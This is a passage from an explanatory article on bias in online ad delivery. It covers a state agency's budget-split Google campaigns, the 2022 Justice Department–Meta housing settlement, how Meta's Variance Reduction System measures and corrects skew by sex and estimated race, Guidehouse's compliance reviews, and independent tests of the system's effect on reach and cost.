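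The survey was in English and didn't seek out people who receive food benefits. Respondents also lost nothing themselves by choosing fewer applications. GetCalFresh nevertheless changed its budget afterwards so that Spanish speakers' share of applicants would roughly match their share of the county's poor.

### A state agency tries to balance its audience

Koenecke later worked with Isabel Corpus on the US state agency's Google Search ads for its small-business website. Women were underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its ads to reach women and men equally so that they wouldn't widen the gap.

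The agency's marketing contractor had set up two campaigns that differed only in whether Google was told to maximize clicks or "conversions", which here meant a further click on one of the website's useful links. Over 31 weeks, among people whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign. The skew towards men was consistent from week to week in the click campaign, while the conversion campaign fluctuated in both directions.

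Corpus and Koenecke suggest that response rates may explain the difference. Men clicked on the ad more often, so a campaign optimized for clicks would tend to favor them, though women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website. There is little sign that price explains the difference in the click campaign, since men accounted for 56.3% of the spending and 55.0% of the impressions. But as in the science-careers test, the agency's bills exclude the auctions it lost.

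One remedy is a *budget split*, which divides a campaign into several, each with its own budget and aimed at one group. (Imana and colleagues have compared this method with Meta's remedy.) The agency could spend the same on separate campaigns for men and women. On Google, however, this would exclude everyone labelled "unknown", whom advertisers can't target separately. Earlier research suggests that people without a label are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason not to exclude them.

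On Google, a campaign that excludes men and one that excludes women can both reach unknown users, whose gender Google doesn't know. Corpus and Koenecke kept an agency's campaigns from competing for these users by including them in only one campaign at a time. For some hours of the week, the agency ran one campaign for women alone and another for men and unknown users. At other times, it ran one for men alone and another for women and unknown users. It spent half of the budget on each side for six weeks in January and February 2025.

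| Who each campaign could reach | Men's share of spending, click campaign | Men's share of impressions, click campaign | Men's share of impressions, conversion campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One sex and unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One sex only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

In the click campaign, the parts that targeted only one sex clearly reduced the skew. At the scale of the original campaign, they would have shown the ad to more than 4,000 additional women, compared with about 400 for the parts that included unknown users. Corpus and Koenecke describe the smaller change as a reduction too, but the 99% confidence interval for the 54.7% figure runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the true share might not have changed. The small shift in the conversion campaign might not reflect a real change either. Including unknown users kept them in the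 audience, but the trial doesn't establish that it improved the balance between men and women.

Spending equally on men and women didn't produce equal audiences, because women cost more to reach when the agency targeted each group separately. The figures for the click campaign imply a difference of about 10% per impression, so spending roughly 52% of the budget on women would have evened out the impressions. In the conversion campaign, by contrast, the equal split turned a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men. An advertiser that splits its budget this way has to keep checking the results and adjusting the split.

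Every version of the split also cost more per impression than the original campaign. Targeting one sex at a time cost the most. Including users whose sex was unknown cost less and also narrowed the difference in cost between men and women. A public agency with a fixed budget would therefore probably reach fewer people if it balanced its audience.

Seasonal differences complicate all of these comparisons, because the original campaigns ran from April to November and the split ones ran in midwinter, when rivals may have been bidding differently. Google also takes time to learn whom to show a new campaign to, and six weeks may not have been long enough for the results to settle. Users of unknown gender add some uncertainty too, but when Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possible mixes of men and women among them, the estimates changed little unless the group was mostly men.

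The method works only where an advertiser may target by sex, so it can't be used for job or housing ads. Lambrecht and Tucker had tried to advertise the science-careers website to men and women separately. Facebook rejected the ads because its rules against discrimination did not let a job-related ad exclude either sex.

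## The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

Housing and job advertisers on Meta can't split their budgets by sex, so any correction has to come from the platform. In 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit by the US government by agreeing to build one for housing ads.

The case began on 13 August 2018, when HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing filed an administrative complaint against Facebook under the Fair Housing Act. HUD investigated and, on 28 March 2019, issued a *charge of discrimination*, which meant that it saw reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Facebook then chose to have a federal court decide the charge instead of HUD's own judges. That choice normally gives the Justice Department 30 days to sue, but the two sides agreed to suspend the deadline while they negotiated, which took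 three years. On 21 June 2022, the department filed its complaint and the settlement together. A federal court in New York approved the settlement six days later.

Because the case settled, the court heard no testimony. Meta denied all wrongdoing, and the court found only that it had jurisdiction and that the settlement was fair, reasonable and in the public interest. It did not decide whether skewed ad delivery can violate the Fair Housing Act or whether Meta's had, so the case sets no precedent on either question.

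### What the government alleged

The complaint covered targeting, lookalike audiences and delivery. The department alleged that Meta had "enabled and encouraged" advertisers to choose audiences by race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog. The National Association of Realtors' summary, *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023), adds that advertisers could use these traits to exclude people. The department also alleged that Meta's lookalike algorithm used protected traits when it searched for users who resembled an advertiser's customers, including in Special Ad Audiences, the version Facebook introduced after its 2019 settlement.

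The allegation about delivery went further than anything in the 2019 settlement. In a January 2023 announcement, the Justice Department said that Meta used information about its users, including their sex and race, in the algorithms that predict which ads are most relevant to each user, and that the audience for a housing ad therefore differed by sex and race from the one the advertiser had selected.

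The department pleaded these violations as both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The disparate treatment claim is fairly direct if Meta's algorithms used people's sex to decide who saw a housing ad, but disparate impact is the stronger claim if they used only clicks and page visits. Outsiders could measure how unequal the audiences were but couldn't see what data the models used, and because the case settled, nobody had to prove what that data was.

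The remedy measures only results, although the government had alleged disparate treatment. The law firm's lawyers noticed this mismatch and said they didn't know whether the government now wanted disparate-impact principles to apply to advertising in general or had found a convenient way to undo the alleged disparate treatment.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum that the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The changes to Meta's advertising system mattered much more than the penalty.

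Meta had to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audiences by the end of 2022 and could not bring back lookalike audiences for housing. It also had to keep the targeting limits it had accepted in 2019. The Justice Department had 30 days to object to any new targeting option Meta proposed for housing advertisers, and Meta needed the court's approval to add one the department opposed. Meta also had to keep housing ads searchable by anyone and train several groups of employees in the Fair Housing Act, including machine learning staff and ad ranking engineers.

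For delivery, Meta promised to develop the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS), which would make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it. When the Justice Department announced the settlement in June 2022, it said Meta had never before agreed to change its delivery algorithms in response to a civil rights lawsuit.

The parties had not yet agreed on how well the system had to work, and they gave themselves until 16 December 2022 to set targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. They agreed on targets on 6 January 2023, three weeks late. In a joint letter to Judge Koeltl, the Justice Department mentioned a court order of 30 December, which presumably gave them the extra time. The agreement on targets extended the settlement to 27 June 2026, four years after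 the court approved it.

In return, the government gave up its existing claims for good once VRS was in place. It also promised not to bring another Fair Housing Act suit over the same allegations while the agreement lasted.

Meta promised to correct ad delivery for sex and estimated race or ethnicity. VRS does not address religion, disability or family status, which the Fair Housing Act also protects, so a landlord's ad could meet every target and still reach hardly any parents.

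### The baseline and the variance formula

An audience is balanced or unbalanced only in comparison with something. The settlement compares it with the eligible audience, but counts only users who saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. People who see more ads count for more. For each group *g*, such as women, the *eligible ratio* is

$$\text{eligible ratio}_g = \frac{\text{impressions of all ads shown to eligible users in group } g}{\text{impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users}}$$

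with both counts taken over those 30 days.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible to see an ad for a flat. If each woman saw 300 ads in the last month and each man saw 200, the eligible ratio is 60% women and 40% men. Showing the ad equally often to women and men would count as a skew towards men. The weighting makes some sense, because Meta can show people an ad only while they are using its platforms, but it means that delivery counts as balanced only if people in the group that uses the platforms more also see the ad more.

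Under the settlement, the consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's figures as an outside reviewer. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reports with that title, says that the weights come from housing ads only. This is probably a mistake, since the settlement counts ads of any kind, as does the account Imana and colleagues drew from Meta's technical papers. The difference matters because if Meta had been showing housing ads mostly to women, that pattern would count as normal in a baseline made from housing ads alone.

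The *delivery ratio* is a group's share of the impressions of the ad itself. *Variance* combines the gaps between the two ratios:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\,\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\,\right|$$

If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\left(|0.5-0.4| + |0.5-0.6|\right) = 0.1$$

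or 10%. Without the half, the formula would count each misplaced impression twice, as a loss for men and a gain for women. A variance of 10% therefore means that a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. The settlement calls this the "earth mover's distance", from the idea of shifting soil between heaps. Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else, the spread of a set of numbers.

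Meta calculates variance for race separately, with four groups: white, African American, Hispanic and everyone else. Because the formula adds up the gaps, a small group can lose most of its share without producing a high variance. Suppose the eligible ratios are 60% white, 18% Hispanic, 12% African American and 10% other. If white users receive 69% of an ad's impressions and African American users receive 3%, with the other shares unchanged, the variance is 9%. That is within the settlement's 10% threshold, even though African American users received only a quarter of the share that their eligible ratio implies.

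### How the system moves bids

A housing ad first competes in Meta's auctions like any other ad. In a technical post, Meta (2023) explains that once enough people have seen the ad, VRS measures the delivery ratios and compares them with the eligible ratios. If they differ, VRS changes the ad's chances of winning, and it repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

The Variance Reduction System adjusts ad delivery with a multiplier. Meta's post describes an adjustment to its existing pacing multiplier, while Imana and colleagues describe a new multiplier on the advertiser's bid. Either way, the higher the multiplier, the more likely the ad is to win a particular user's slot.

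In the earlier example of a warehouse job ad, the ad was worth 7 cents for a user with a 3% chance of clicking and 4 cents for a user with a 1.5% chance, and the best rival was worth 5 cents in both auctions. A multiplier of 1.5 on the bid for the second user would give

$$2 \times 0.015 \times 1.5 + 0.01 = 0.055$$

and the ad would win with 5.5 cents. A multiplier of 0.6 for the first user would reduce the ad's value from 7 cents to 4.6, and it would lose. These multipliers are invented. Meta doesn't tell advertisers what multiplier it used or whether VRS affected their campaign at all.

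A machine learning model determines whether to adjust up or down. Its two inputs are the latest measurement of the ad's variance and the summary of the user's behavior that Timmaraju and colleagues described. The model doesn't receive the user's sex or race, so it estimates from the summary whether showing the ad to this person would bring the audience closer to the baseline.

Meta trains the model with *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to achieve a set goal. The training is *offline*, meaning it happens before Meta uses the model in live auctions. Meta wrote in its post that the goal is to reduce variance "no matter the cause of that variance". VRS should therefore respond in much the same way whether the platform has underestimated women's interest in an ad, women really click on it less, or rival advertisers pay more to reach them. If a click prediction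 is mistaken, VRS raises the bid until the ad can win despite the prediction, rather than correcting it. Someone has to bear the cost of the higher bid, which Imana and colleagues later set out to measure.

The system makes a single adjustment for each user, which has to serve both balance by sex and balance by race. If an ad has reached too few women and too many Hispanic users, a higher bid for a Hispanic woman would improve the balance by sex but worsen the balance by race. Meta says that the system must not always prioritize one aim over the other, and concedes that it is unlikely to achieve both perfectly.

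Small campaigns are harder to correct because VRS can adjust delivery only after it has measurements, and an ad with few impressions gives the system little opportunity to adjust. A landlord advertising one flat might spend the whole budget before VRS has made much difference.

### Estimating race from surname and zip code

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census data on who has a given surname with census data on who lives in a given place. In its standard form, the probability that someone with surname *s* in zip code *z* belongs to racial group *r* is

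$$P(r \mid s, z) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(z \mid r)}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid s)\,P(z \mid k)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the racial groups *k*.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a certain zip code contains one in 10,000 of the country's white residents and four in 10,000 of its Black residents. For a person with that name in that zip code, the weights are 0.6 × 1 for white and 0.4 × 4 for Black, so the estimated probability of being Black is 1.6 out of 2.2, or 73%. The formula assumes that within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

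Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability that the user belongs to it passes 50%. Otherwise the user's race is "unknown", and Meta leaves that user's impressions out of the calculation for race. It also leaves out impressions if it doesn't know the user's zip code, if too few people live there, or if the ad's audience on a given day has fewer than ten users.

As the North Carolina voter data showed, such estimates of race are often wrong for individuals, and the errors tend to make gaps between racial groups look smaller. An ad's variance by estimated race may therefore understate its variance by actual race.

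Meta then adds random noise to the racial totals, a technique called *differential privacy*, so that nobody can use them to work out a particular person's race. To test the effect of the noise, Guidehouse invented a set of users and housing ads and had Meta process them 30 times. The noise raised the ads' average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%. The effect was very uneven, and one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% although the underlying data never changed.

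The average went up because variance can't be negative. If an ad matches its baseline exactly, any noise moves it away. The privacy protection therefore usually makes Meta's compliance figures look worse than they should. In October 2024, Guidehouse found that noise could make the figures look better if many ads had very few impressions, or if an unusual number of ads were just above a threshold, because noise would push some of them under it. Guidehouse checked the real ads and found more of them just below the thresholds than just above. It accepted the remaining risk from ads with few impressions as a reasonable consequence of Meta's method.

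The choice of cut-off affects the results more than the noise does. When Guidehouse raised the cut-off from 50% to 60% on the same invented data, without noise in either case, average variance rose from 5.0% to 9.3%, and the share of ads with a variance of 10% or less fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. This may be partly because a stricter cut-off leaves fewer people with an assigned race, and small numbers vary more by chance. Guidehouse approved of Meta's choice of 50% because the usual range in finance is 50% to 60%. Real ads might be less sensitive to the cut-off than invented ones, but a firm could stay within normal practice and report very different results for the same ads.

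### The coverage targets

The settlement sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than a threshold, so it doesn't require every ad to be balanced. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed at the final level. The table gives all three steps for the larger ads and only the final level for the wider group.

| Variance threshold | More than 1,000 impressions, by 30 April 2023 | More than 1,000 impressions, by 31 August 2023 | More than 1,000 impressions, from 31 December 2023 | At least 300 impressions, from 31 December 2023 |
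|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

The 81.0% target means that at least 81 of every 100 housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions must have a variance of 10% or less for estimated race. The other 19 can have any variance. VRS also runs on ads with fewer than 300 impressions, but no target applies to them.

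The targets for race are lower than those for sex. Meta can't measure race as well, and the privacy noise alone adds some variance. Comparing four groups instead of two also makes chance differences more likely. The targets therefore don't reliably show whether Meta's delivery skews more by race than by sex.

Coverage also doesn't measure how much VRS changed, because some ads would have been within the thresholds without it. In January 2023, the Justice Department said the system would "substantially reduce" variances. It had met with Meta monthly to discuss the system's test results, so it probably had before-and-after figures to support this. The targets include no such comparison. Imana and colleagues have several other criticisms of the targets, including that they count impressions instead of people.

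### What Guidehouse reported

Every four months, Meta had to send the department and the reviewer a report on its coverage. Guidehouse found that Meta met all eight targets in each of the five periods it reported on. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance threshold | Jan–Apr 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
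| Sex, 10% or less | 89.7% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 81.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.7% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Coverage for race improved in every period. By the summer of 2024, about one in seven housing ads still had a variance above 10% for estimated race, and about one in twenty did for sex. Part of the change between the third and fourth periods could be because Meta changed which ads it counted. In 2023, it included only ads that started and finished within the same four-month period, which left out long campaigns. From 2024, it included any ad that finished within the period.

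Most of the reports' text covers the details of Meta's measurements. In October 2023, Guidehouse tested how Meta picks the sample of users from which it estimates an ad's eligible ratios. Meta uses a sample because calculating the ratios for everyone eligible would be impractical when an ad is open to millions of people. On invented data, Meta's samples had nearly the same mix of sexes and races as the population they came from. For example, women were 54.43% of the invented users and 54.41% of those sampled.

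The tests also led Meta to find a fault in its sampling software. In the report for the end of 2023, Guidehouse explained that the software was supposed to draw about 6,000 users for each sample but often returned fewer. In the five weeks for which Meta had data, about one sample in ten contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. The report also covered the first period with the final targets, when Meta's results were closest to them. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10% threshold was 81.3% against a target of 80.1%.

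Guidehouse concluded that the fault could not have changed the outcome. It treated any sample of more than 385 users as large enough, estimated the worst effect that smaller samples could have had, and found it was less than the margin by which Meta had passed. The 385 cut-off comes from a standard formula, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for a sample of that size and about 1.3 points for a sample of 6,000. The tighter variance threshold is also 5%, so a single sample of 385 could make a balanced ad appear to fail it, or hide a real imbalance. But few samples were that small, and an ad that runs for several days gets a new sample each day, so the errors partly cancel out. Guidehouse's conclusion is therefore probably right, although its cut-off was lenient.

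In June 2024, Guidehouse reported that Meta had replaced the faulty software in mid-January. It had also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of its calculations because advertisers had labelled them as job or credit ads too. VRS had still adjusted these ads, and Meta met the targets once Guidehouse included them.

### What Guidehouse could not check

In all five reports, Guidehouse's calculation of coverage matched Meta's to the first decimal place for every target. For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the total impressions for each sex and race, both for the ad and for its eligible audience. Guidehouse put these totals into the variance formula and counted the ads below each threshold. This confirmed that Meta had done the arithmetic correctly, but any errors in the totals would have affected both calculations in the same way.

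Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions to check the totals against. Meta, citing limits on data storage, doesn't keep a full list of each ad's eligible audience. The list exists only briefly, while the software takes its sample. So Guidehouse tested the earlier steps on invented data, which it made from census lists of surnames and zip codes. Those tests are good evidence that the method works as Meta describes when Meta runs it on a test file, but they can't show what happened to real ads.

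Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse also ran no ads of its own, so it had no independent measurement of who saw ads. It received no information on costs either, and couldn't tell whether advertisers were paying more or reaching fewer people because of VRS.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, but the department had to approve the choice, and the settlement barred any firm that had already worked for either side on the matter. The review was probably narrow more because of how the parties defined the task than because of Meta's role in choosing and paying the reviewer. Guidehouse had to verify that Meta met the coverage targets, and it had a right to the information it needed to do so, with the court as the last resort in a dispute. Its task did not include assessing whether the targets measured anything useful to people looking for homes.

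### Extension to job and credit ads

The settlement covers only housing, including related services such as mortgages, home insurance and appraisals. In October 2023, Roy Austin, then Meta's deputy general counsel for civil rights, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States. Meta would also introduce the system for housing and job ads in Canada by the end of that month, he wrote.

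The settlement's targets and outside review did not cover job ads, so Meta could have changed or withdrawn VRS for those ads at any time without violating the agreement. It also doesn't appear to have published coverage figures for them. Most of the experiments in earlier sections concern job ads, so the official reports don't show whether the skew in those experiments has shrunk.

In January 2025, Meta replaced its credit category for US advertisers with a broader one for "financial products and services". It told software developers that the audience restrictions for housing and job ads would also apply to the new category.

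### After June 2026

Publication of the reports stopped long before the settlement was due to end. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. In a copy of the page from December 2025, the last revision was still dated 21 January 2025. The US Attorney's office in New York has a separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, which as of January 2026 had last been revised on 24 January 2025. Austin promised in December 2023 that Meta would post the reports on its own site "on an ongoing basis", but his page had no new entries by July 2026.

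Under the four-month schedule, Meta and Guidehouse owed the department at least five more reports, covering September 2024 to April 2026. They may well have written these reports. The settlement's reporting rules required them to send the reports to the department and didn't mention publication. Without the reports, the public can't know whether Meta met its targets in the last 22 months of the agreement.

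The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have said publicly what happened to VRS after that date. Meta may still be running it, since the system was already built and Meta had extended it to job and credit ads without a court order. But once the term ended, the settlement no longer required Meta to run VRS, meet the coverage targets or pay for a reviewer. An advertiser cannot tell from its own account whether the system is on.

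Meta still has a separate category for housing, job and financial ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only minor edits to Meta's page about the category in August 2026. That page covers what advertisers must declare, so it gives little information about how Meta delivers the ads.

The government's promise not to sue lasted only as long as the settlement. The government can't revive the claims it gave up, which covered Meta's conduct up to June 2022. Under the agreement's wording, it could bring a new case if Meta's delivery of housing ads became skewed again, but it would no longer receive regular figures from Meta that might reveal the problem.

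## Independent tests of the Variance Reduction System

The compliance reports use Meta's own figures. In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first test of VRS that didn't rely on those figures, using ads they bought themselves. They also examined the settlement to find the least Meta could do and still meet its targets. Some of their criticisms are based on the settlement's wording and others on the ads. The difference matters because a gap in the wording isn't evidence that Meta exploited it.

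### What the terms permit

The settlement measures balance in impressions, and an ad can gain impressions without reaching anyone new. Suppose the baseline for an ad is half men and half women. If Meta shows the ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets 100 impressions and the variance is zero. No sensible ad system would do this, but milder cases could easily pass unnoticed. Imana and colleagues therefore recommend measuring variance in reach instead.

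An ad can also meet the system's targets and still miss people who belong to two groups at once. If the baseline were evenly split by sex and by race, an ad shown only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers, would be balanced on both measures but reach no Black women. Ebadolahi, whose explainer for Upturn draws on the study, lists this among the system's shortcomings.

The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it has. Under the final target for estimated race, 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions can miss the 10% threshold. To see how many impressions this could leave out, Imana and colleagues took about 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19% had 1.03 billion of the sample's 1.3 billion impressions, or 78.9%, while a random 19% would have had about 250 million. Under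 the final target, 39% of ads may miss the stricter 5% threshold, and the largest 39% had 90.3% of the impressions.

A few large ads may dominate housing advertising less than they dominate political advertising in a presidential election year, although the researchers say the pattern fits other data that Meta has published. They propose setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

Nobody has shown that Meta left out the largest ads. According to Guidehouse, 85.5% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10% threshold for estimated race in the summer of 2024, compared with 83.8% of all those with at least 300. The second group includes the first, so ads with 300 to 1,000 impressions must have done worse than 83.8%. If Meta had been exempting its bigger advertisers, the ads with more impressions should have done worse instead. But an ad with 1,200 impressions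 is still small, and the few ads with a million could have done poorly without much effect on these figures.

In *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*, the journalist Albert (2023) quotes Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the ACLU on this problem. He noticed that Guidehouse's first report didn't break down the ads above 1,000 impressions by size. Guidehouse had each ad's impression totals, so it could have checked whether the ads that missed the thresholds were unusually large.

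The third gap is that the Justice Department's agreement with Meta sets no minimum for how many people an ad must reach and no limit on what the correction may cost the advertiser. Meta could therefore comply by levelling down, which means showing the ad to fewer people in the overrepresented group instead of more people in the underrepresented one. Baumann had found this risk of parity rules in simulations, and the researchers could test for it by buying ads.

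### The same ad with and without VRS

Meta doesn't let advertisers switch VRS on and off, and it may reject a housing ad that runs without the housing label. Imana and colleagues therefore advertised things other than housing. They ran each ad once without a label and once with the housing label, because public statements by Meta and the Justice Department imply that this label turns VRS on.

The researchers used six ads. They expected Meta to show one, for a hair product, mostly to Black women and another, for golf, mostly to white men. Two were for colleges from their earlier study, one was for insurance and one for a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with website visits as the objective, and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers aimed the ads at lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They ran three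 pairs of each ad to measure balance by race and three to measure balance by sex, for a total of 36 pairs.

In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers used the race that voters stated when they registered, whereas VRS uses estimates. VRS therefore seems to reduce variance by people's actual race too, which Meta's compliance figures could not show.

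The test is much less informative about sex, because variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, which left the system little to correct.

Meta's own test also found a large effect. Timmaraju and colleagues randomly assigned ads to run with or without VRS for two weeks. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, the best version of the system cut the share with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for estimated race. The settlement's targets include no such comparison. If VRS had the same proportional effect when Meta was only just meeting its final targets, roughly four in ten housing ads would have missed the 10% threshold for sex without it, and roughly the same share would have missed it for race. This estimate is rough because Meta tested an early version and may have improved the system later.

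### How much depends on the baseline

To calculate variance, Imana and colleagues needed each ad's eligible ratios, but they didn't have Meta's records of past impressions. Instead, they used the average audience of all their ads that ran with VRS as the baseline. That audience was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women.

Using the ads' average audience as the baseline is partly circular. If VRS had steered every ad towards the wrong mix, the average would have moved too, and the ads would still have appeared close to their baseline. The choice of baseline also affects how skewed the uncorrected ads look. An audience that was 53% Black is 11 percentage points from a baseline of 42%, but only 3 points from an even split.

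The researchers could partly check their estimated baseline. Meta can show ads only to the listed voters it matches to accounts, and it gives advertisers a range for the number matched. Using the middle of each range, the researchers calculated that the matched voters were 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% men and 55% women. These figures don't come from ad delivery, and they are very close to the baseline. They don't reflect how many ads each group normally sees, but they make a large error in the baseline seem unlikely.

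The 43% baseline may not be the right one. The lists contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched fewer of the Black voters to accounts, and VRS used the resulting imbalance as its target. It reduced the Black share of the hair ad's audience from 60%–65% to 43%–44%. If VRS worked as strongly on job ads, it could cause the same reduction for an employer whose ad happened to reach many Black users.

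Timmaraju and colleagues argue that the eligible audience is a good baseline because it reflects whom the advertiser wants to reach and doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms. The list of eligible users doesn't depend on those algorithms, but the weighting might, since it counts the ads Meta has already shown each user. Ebadolahi argues that a fair system should define its goal without reference to past delivery.

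Another weakness is that the two ads in a pair went to different lists of voters. Imana and colleagues did this so that the ads wouldn't bid against each other, but one ad could still have faced tougher competition from other advertisers. They also didn't repeat the tests with the races swapped between regions, which would have doubled the cost, so some of the racial skew in the uncorrected ads may be due to region instead. Neither problem is likely to have made VRS appear to reduce variance by race in all 18 pairs. Chance differences in competition are a greater concern for the smaller effects on reach and cost.

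### Fewer people for the same money

With VRS on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.02% higher. The two figures measure nearly the same effect, because every ad had a $20 budget. If $20 reaches 1,000 people without VRS and 902 with it, the cost per thousand people rises from $20 to about $22.17. Meta collects $20 in both cases, but the advertiser reaches fewer people.

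The researchers looked for levelling down in the six pairs for the hair product. Both groups saw less of the ad with VRS in one of the three pairs that compared Black and white users and in all three that compared men and women. In another race pair, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other didn't make a corresponding gain. The version of the paper published in June 2025 contained an error in the figures for men. The researchers later corrected it, and they say it doesn't affect their conclusions.

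Men and women both lost out even though the ads had so little skew by sex. This may be a side effect of correcting for race, which VRS does at the same time, because the hair ad was heavily skewed by race.

Meta's engineers describe a mechanism that could produce such losses, because it is more reliable at keeping an ad away from people than at getting it to them. In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues found most effective, VRS multiplies an ad's bid for a user by one of two fixed numbers. They set the higher number so that it would lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the lower so that it would drop the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

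The model also has one component for sex and another for race. VRS raises a bid only if both components indicate that it should, and in this version it lowers all other bids. Suppose an ad has reached too many men and too many white users. Taken literally, the rule would raise the bid for Black women but lower it for white women and Black men, even though the ad has reached too few women and too few Black users. The ad's budget would then go to a narrower set of people, at higher bids. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the bids, so they couldn't confirm that this is why their ads reached fewer people.

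Meta also tested a version that could raise bids but not lower them. This version cut the share of ads above the 10% threshold by 54% for sex and 30% for estimated race, compared with 76% and 54% for the other version. Although less effective, raising bids alone would probably take less away from the better-served group. The engineers' paper gives no figures for reach or cost under either version, although Meta must have been able to measure both.

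The averages of 10% and 12% may not apply to ordinary housing ads. None of the test ads was for housing, and the researchers chose ads that they expected to be skewed. An ad that is already nearly balanced should need less correction and might lose fewer viewers. The test ads were also small and ran for only a day, and the researchers noticed that VRS took a few hours to take effect. A campaign that ran for weeks would spend a larger share of its budget under the correction. It could therefore lose more viewers, or it could lose fewer if VRS had time to find better ways to balance the audience.

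### Job and credit ads

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit ads. They ran the hair ad again, declaring it first as a job ad and then as a credit ad, and targeted three audiences each time.

| Label on the hair ad | Black share of the audience | Distance from the 42% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
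| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

With the job and credit labels, the audience was much closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing result, and variance stayed above 10% every time. All three labels belong to Meta's special ad categories, so being in a special category can't alone explain why the housing label changed the audience. This supports the researchers' assumption that VRS caused the change.

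The result for jobs and credit rests on three audiences and one ad, which was for a hair product rather than a job or loan. It doesn't prove that VRS was off. Meta may have been running a weaker version, with looser thresholds or smaller multipliers, which would fit the slight drop from the unlabelled result. Imana and colleagues add the test to the evidence that self-regulation is rarely enough, but a single ad is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Their narrower recommendation, that Meta publish the variance and coverage targets it uses for job and credit ads, is easier to accept, because without those targets outsiders can't tell what the extension commits Meta to.

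If the result holds for real job ads, much of the skew that researchers found in job advertising before 2023 could have remained after Meta extended VRS to job ads.

### Splitting the budget instead

The researchers then tested whether any correction would have cost as much. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared their combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used VRS and was open to all four groups. Using the same six ads, and three audiences each for race and for sex, they made another 36 comparisons.

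In the vast majority of cases, the split campaigns reached more people than VRS did, whether the researchers counted Black, white, male or female users. They also cost less per person. One likely reason is that Meta's system could still show each small campaign's ads to the people who were cheapest to reach and most responsive, while VRS has to outbid rivals for whichever users the model selects.

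This is good evidence that VRS costs more than it needs to, but weaker evidence that splitting the budget would satisfy the settlement. The researchers list variance among the measures they compared, but they report results only for reach and cost. They also warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. The split also has a different target, since it gives half of the money to Black users, who make up about 43% of the people Meta can reach from the lists.

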